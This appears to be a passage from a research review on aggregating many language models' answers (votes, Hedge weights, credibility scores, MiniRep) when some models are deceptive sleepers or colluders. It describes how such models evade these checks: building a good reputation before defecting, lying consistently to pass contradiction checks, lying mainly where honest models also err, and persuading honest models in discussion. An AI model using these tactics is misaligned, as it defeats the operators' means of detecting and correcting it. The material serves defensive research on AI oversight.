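This weakens the earlier results in which a vote was practically never wrong, because they assumed independent errors. Suppose the honest models err on 5% of decisions with a correlation of 0.39, and the difficulty of decisions follows a beta distribution, a common choice for such data. Then at least 41 of the 90 honest models err in about 3% of rounds. Ten colluders win a yes-or-no vote in those rounds, but in most of those rounds the honest models would have chosen the wrong answer even without colluders. Consulting a person only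 when the vote is close would also leave the wrong answer in place in most of those rounds. The vote is still much better than following a model picked at random, which gives the wrong answer 14.5% of the time if ten models always lie.

Weighted averages have a similar problem, because errors in the same direction don't cancel out. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions were correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates. The average correlation between two models' errors was about 0.65 by measures that limit the effect of extreme values, and was not clearly higher within model families than across them.

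### Whether different families help

Choosing models from different families may reduce these correlations without preventing many shared mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for how often two models are wrong together. If they err at rates p₁ and p₂ with correlation r, the chance is

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

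Gorbett and colleagues used probes to read which claims 15 open models treated as true, and found average correlations of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them. If two models each err on 5% of claims, the chance that both err on a given claim is 0.25% when their errors are independent, about 2.0% when the correlation is 0.36, and about 1.5% when it is 0.26.

In their data, pairing models from different families made even less difference than the formula suggests for equally accurate models. The share of false claims that both models accepted was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With a second kind of probe, the share was 8.4% within families and slightly higher, 8.9%, across them. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% for individual pairs, so an operator would do better to measure how often particular models fail together than to rely on their families.

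Gorbett and colleagues also propose a check that needs no answer key. The operator asks each model about a claim and its opposite, and any model that accepts both must be wrong about one. The check can reveal some mistakes that models share, but a deceptive model can pass it by lying consistently.

The regret bound for a random pick holds for any pattern of losses, so shared mistakes don't affect it. Feedback can help even where a vote fails. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model was right on 90.5%. With feedback after every question and a suitable learning rate, Hedge would be guaranteed a lower expected error rate than that vote after about 350 questions. This is risky because Hedge would give most of the weight to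 the best model, which could be a sleeper.

### Credibility scoring

Ebrahimi and colleagues give every agent a starting credibility score of 0.5. In most set-ups, the agents exchange messages before a coordinator model combines their answers using the scores. GPT-4o mini, acting as the judge, estimates each agent's contribution and gives the team's answer a reward between −1 and 1.

If the agents don't communicate, Ebrahimi and colleagues can calculate each agent's contribution as a Shapley value. For every possible group of the other agents, they compare the team's reward with and without the agent's answer, then take a weighted average of the differences. Five agents form only 32 possible groups, but 100 would form about 10³⁰.

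The two worked examples in the paper don't fit its printed formula, which multiplies an agent's credibility score by 1 + η × contribution × reward. They closely fit a rule that replaces the contribution with the contribution minus the average contribution of 0.2, with η = 0.1. Under that rule, an agent that contributed less than average gains credibility when the team is wrong.

In one example, the team answered C when the right answer was D. One agent had switched to D by the end, but the judge attributed 25% of the team's answer to it, and its score fell from 0.4711 to 0.4688. Under Hedge, that agent would have had zero loss and kept its full weight.

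The main tests used two honest agents and three adversaries instructed to introduce subtle errors without revealing their role. The table shows accuracy when agents exchanged messages over six randomly chosen links. The figures in brackets are gains in percentage points over the same coordinator without credibility scores.

| Model behind all five agents | Grade-school mathematics | High-school mathematics and statistics | Open-ended research questions |
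|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 47.5% (+8) | 35.5% (+15) | 52% (+51) |
| Mistral (7B) | 12% (+6) | 21% (+9) | 86% (+14) |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 75.5% (+10.5) | 43% (+25.5) | 59% (+17) |

The scores helped in all nine cases. When the agents instead passed messages along a chain, the scores helped in most cases but reduced Mistral's accuracy on research questions by 7 points. When the agents didn't communicate, which is closer to Hedge's setting, the gains in fully correct answers on the three mathematics tests were only 2 to 6 points.

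Ebrahimi and colleagues also compared their credibility scores with a single honest agent, a simple majority vote and a rule that chooses the answer most similar to the others. The majority vote did better than the credibility scores on grade-school mathematics, even though most of the agents were adversaries. One reason is that the adversaries sometimes changed to the right answer during the discussion, perhaps because the honest agents persuaded them.

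The results depend heavily on the judge. Replacing GPT-4o mini with Llama 3.2 reduced the accuracy of the Qwen agents on grade-school mathematics by 54%. The weaker judge sometimes returned contributions for only two of the five agents. On 50 programming tasks, GPT-4o mini had a reference solution and test functions but often rewarded programs that didn't work. A single agent solved 32% of those tasks before the agents exchanged messages and 16% afterwards. The team with credibility scores solved 12% or 16%, depending on how the agents communicated.

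### Agents that build a reputation first

*MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests more varied attacks, including agents that behave well until they have a good reputation and then attack on every later task. A few such agents can outvote a larger number of honest ones if votes are weighted only by reputation, as sleepers can under Hedge.

MiniRep therefore adjusts each agent's weight during the task, before the system answers. It measures how well each answer agrees with the others, uses a small verifier model to check whether the answer looks right, and looks for signs of manipulation. These checks supply information from the current round, which any defence needs to stop a sleeper's first defection. MiniRep also limits the combined influence of agents that run on the same underlying model.

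Zhang and colleagues compared MiniRep with seven other methods, including one that weights agents by a single score for past performance. They tried 112 combinations of attack, agents and attacker positions on each of three datasets. On competition mathematics, MiniRep averaged 62% accuracy under attack, compared with 54% for the best alternative, and it beat every alternative in 84 of the 112 combinations. Without attackers, its results on the other datasets were mixed.

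The method requires information about which agents run on the same model, and it relies partly on agreement as a sign of quality. Both are weaknesses if apparently unrelated models make the same mistakes.

The problem is worse if agreement determines the weights. *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (2026) proposes trust weights for models that evaluate other models' answers. After each round, the method multiplies an evaluator's weight by 1 + λ × (0.5 − d), where λ is a learning rate and d is the evaluator's distance from the consensus. If most evaluators overlook the same back door, the method lowers the weight of the one that reports it and raises the weights of the others.

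Discussion among the models creates another risk, because one persistent model can change the answers of honest ones. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, found that beliefs in groups of language models closely follow an equation that social scientists use for human opinions, in which each model's new belief is a weighted mix of its first belief, its current belief and its neighbours' beliefs. If one model never changes its answer and the others give no weight to their first answers, the whole group can end up with that model's answer.

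Abedini and colleagues reduce the effect by lowering trust in suspected adversaries during the discussion. The regret bound doesn't cover mistakes that honest models make because a deceptive model persuaded them, but an operator can avoid these mistakes by collecting each model's answer before it sees any other model's answer.

### A good record on a different skill

An agent's record can also mislead if it comes from a different kind of task. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (Xia and Wang, 2026) analysed published results for 14 agents on 168 tasks involving seven apps. The best agent for phone tasks, for example, was not the best for payments. Choosing the best agent for each app gave an average score of 0.784, compared with 0.743 for always using the best agent overall.

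Keeping a separate record for each skill leaves less evidence in each record, so a system may fill the gaps with results from related skills. Xia and Wang found that this let an agent with a good record on one skill receive tasks requiring another skill it didn't have. Requiring direct evidence for each skill prevented this in their test, although they note that an attacker could still get around the rule at some cost.

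Hedge has a similar weakness if it keeps only one weight per model, because good answers on routine decisions also give a model more influence over critical ones. The operator could keep separate weights for each type of decision, but would then update each set in fewer rounds. With seven equally common types, this raises the ceiling in the running example from 23 to about 61.

### How far the tests are from the theory

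The regret bound holds even against an adversary that knows the weights and chooses the most damaging moment to lie, but the adversaries in these experiments mostly follow instructions or a fixed attack pattern. Ebrahimi and colleagues also hide the judge's contribution scores from their agents. Researchers have trained sleeper models, but neither credibility scoring nor MiniRep appears to have been tested against one.

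Models instructed to lie may be unusually easy to identify. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) describes a market in which language-model agents bet on the answers to 50 questions. Ten honest agents running on the same model were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters. The malicious agents had instructions to bet against the truth, and their errors had a correlation of −0.33 with those of the honest agents. A strategic liar could lie mainly on questions that honest models often get wrong, so that its record looked much like theirs.

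The tests are also short. Some of the main comparisons by Ebrahimi and colleagues use 100 questions, so chance alone typically moves an accuracy near 50% by about 5 percentage points. By the earlier calculation, it takes about 525 rounds to distinguish a model that errs on 3% of decisions from one that errs on 1%. A test of 100 questions can't show what happens when a sleeper behaves well for 5,000 rounds, or whether reweighting limits a model that lies only slightly more often than honest models err.

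In both credibility scoring and MiniRep, the scores arrive before the next task, but some harms an operator fears take months to appear. Many of the tasks also have known answers, which real decisions often lack. An operator who uses a judge model in place of known answers may favour models that resemble the judge. Goel and colleagues found that nine judge models gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after accounting for accuracy. For instance, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model correct 71% of the time and a large Llama model correct 67% of the time, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions of the questions.

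To test the theory more closely, researchers could run Hedge for thousands of rounds on tasks with known answers, after training some of the models to choose when to defect. They could delay, omit or falsify part of the feedback used to update the weights, and use the known answers to measure the actual harm.
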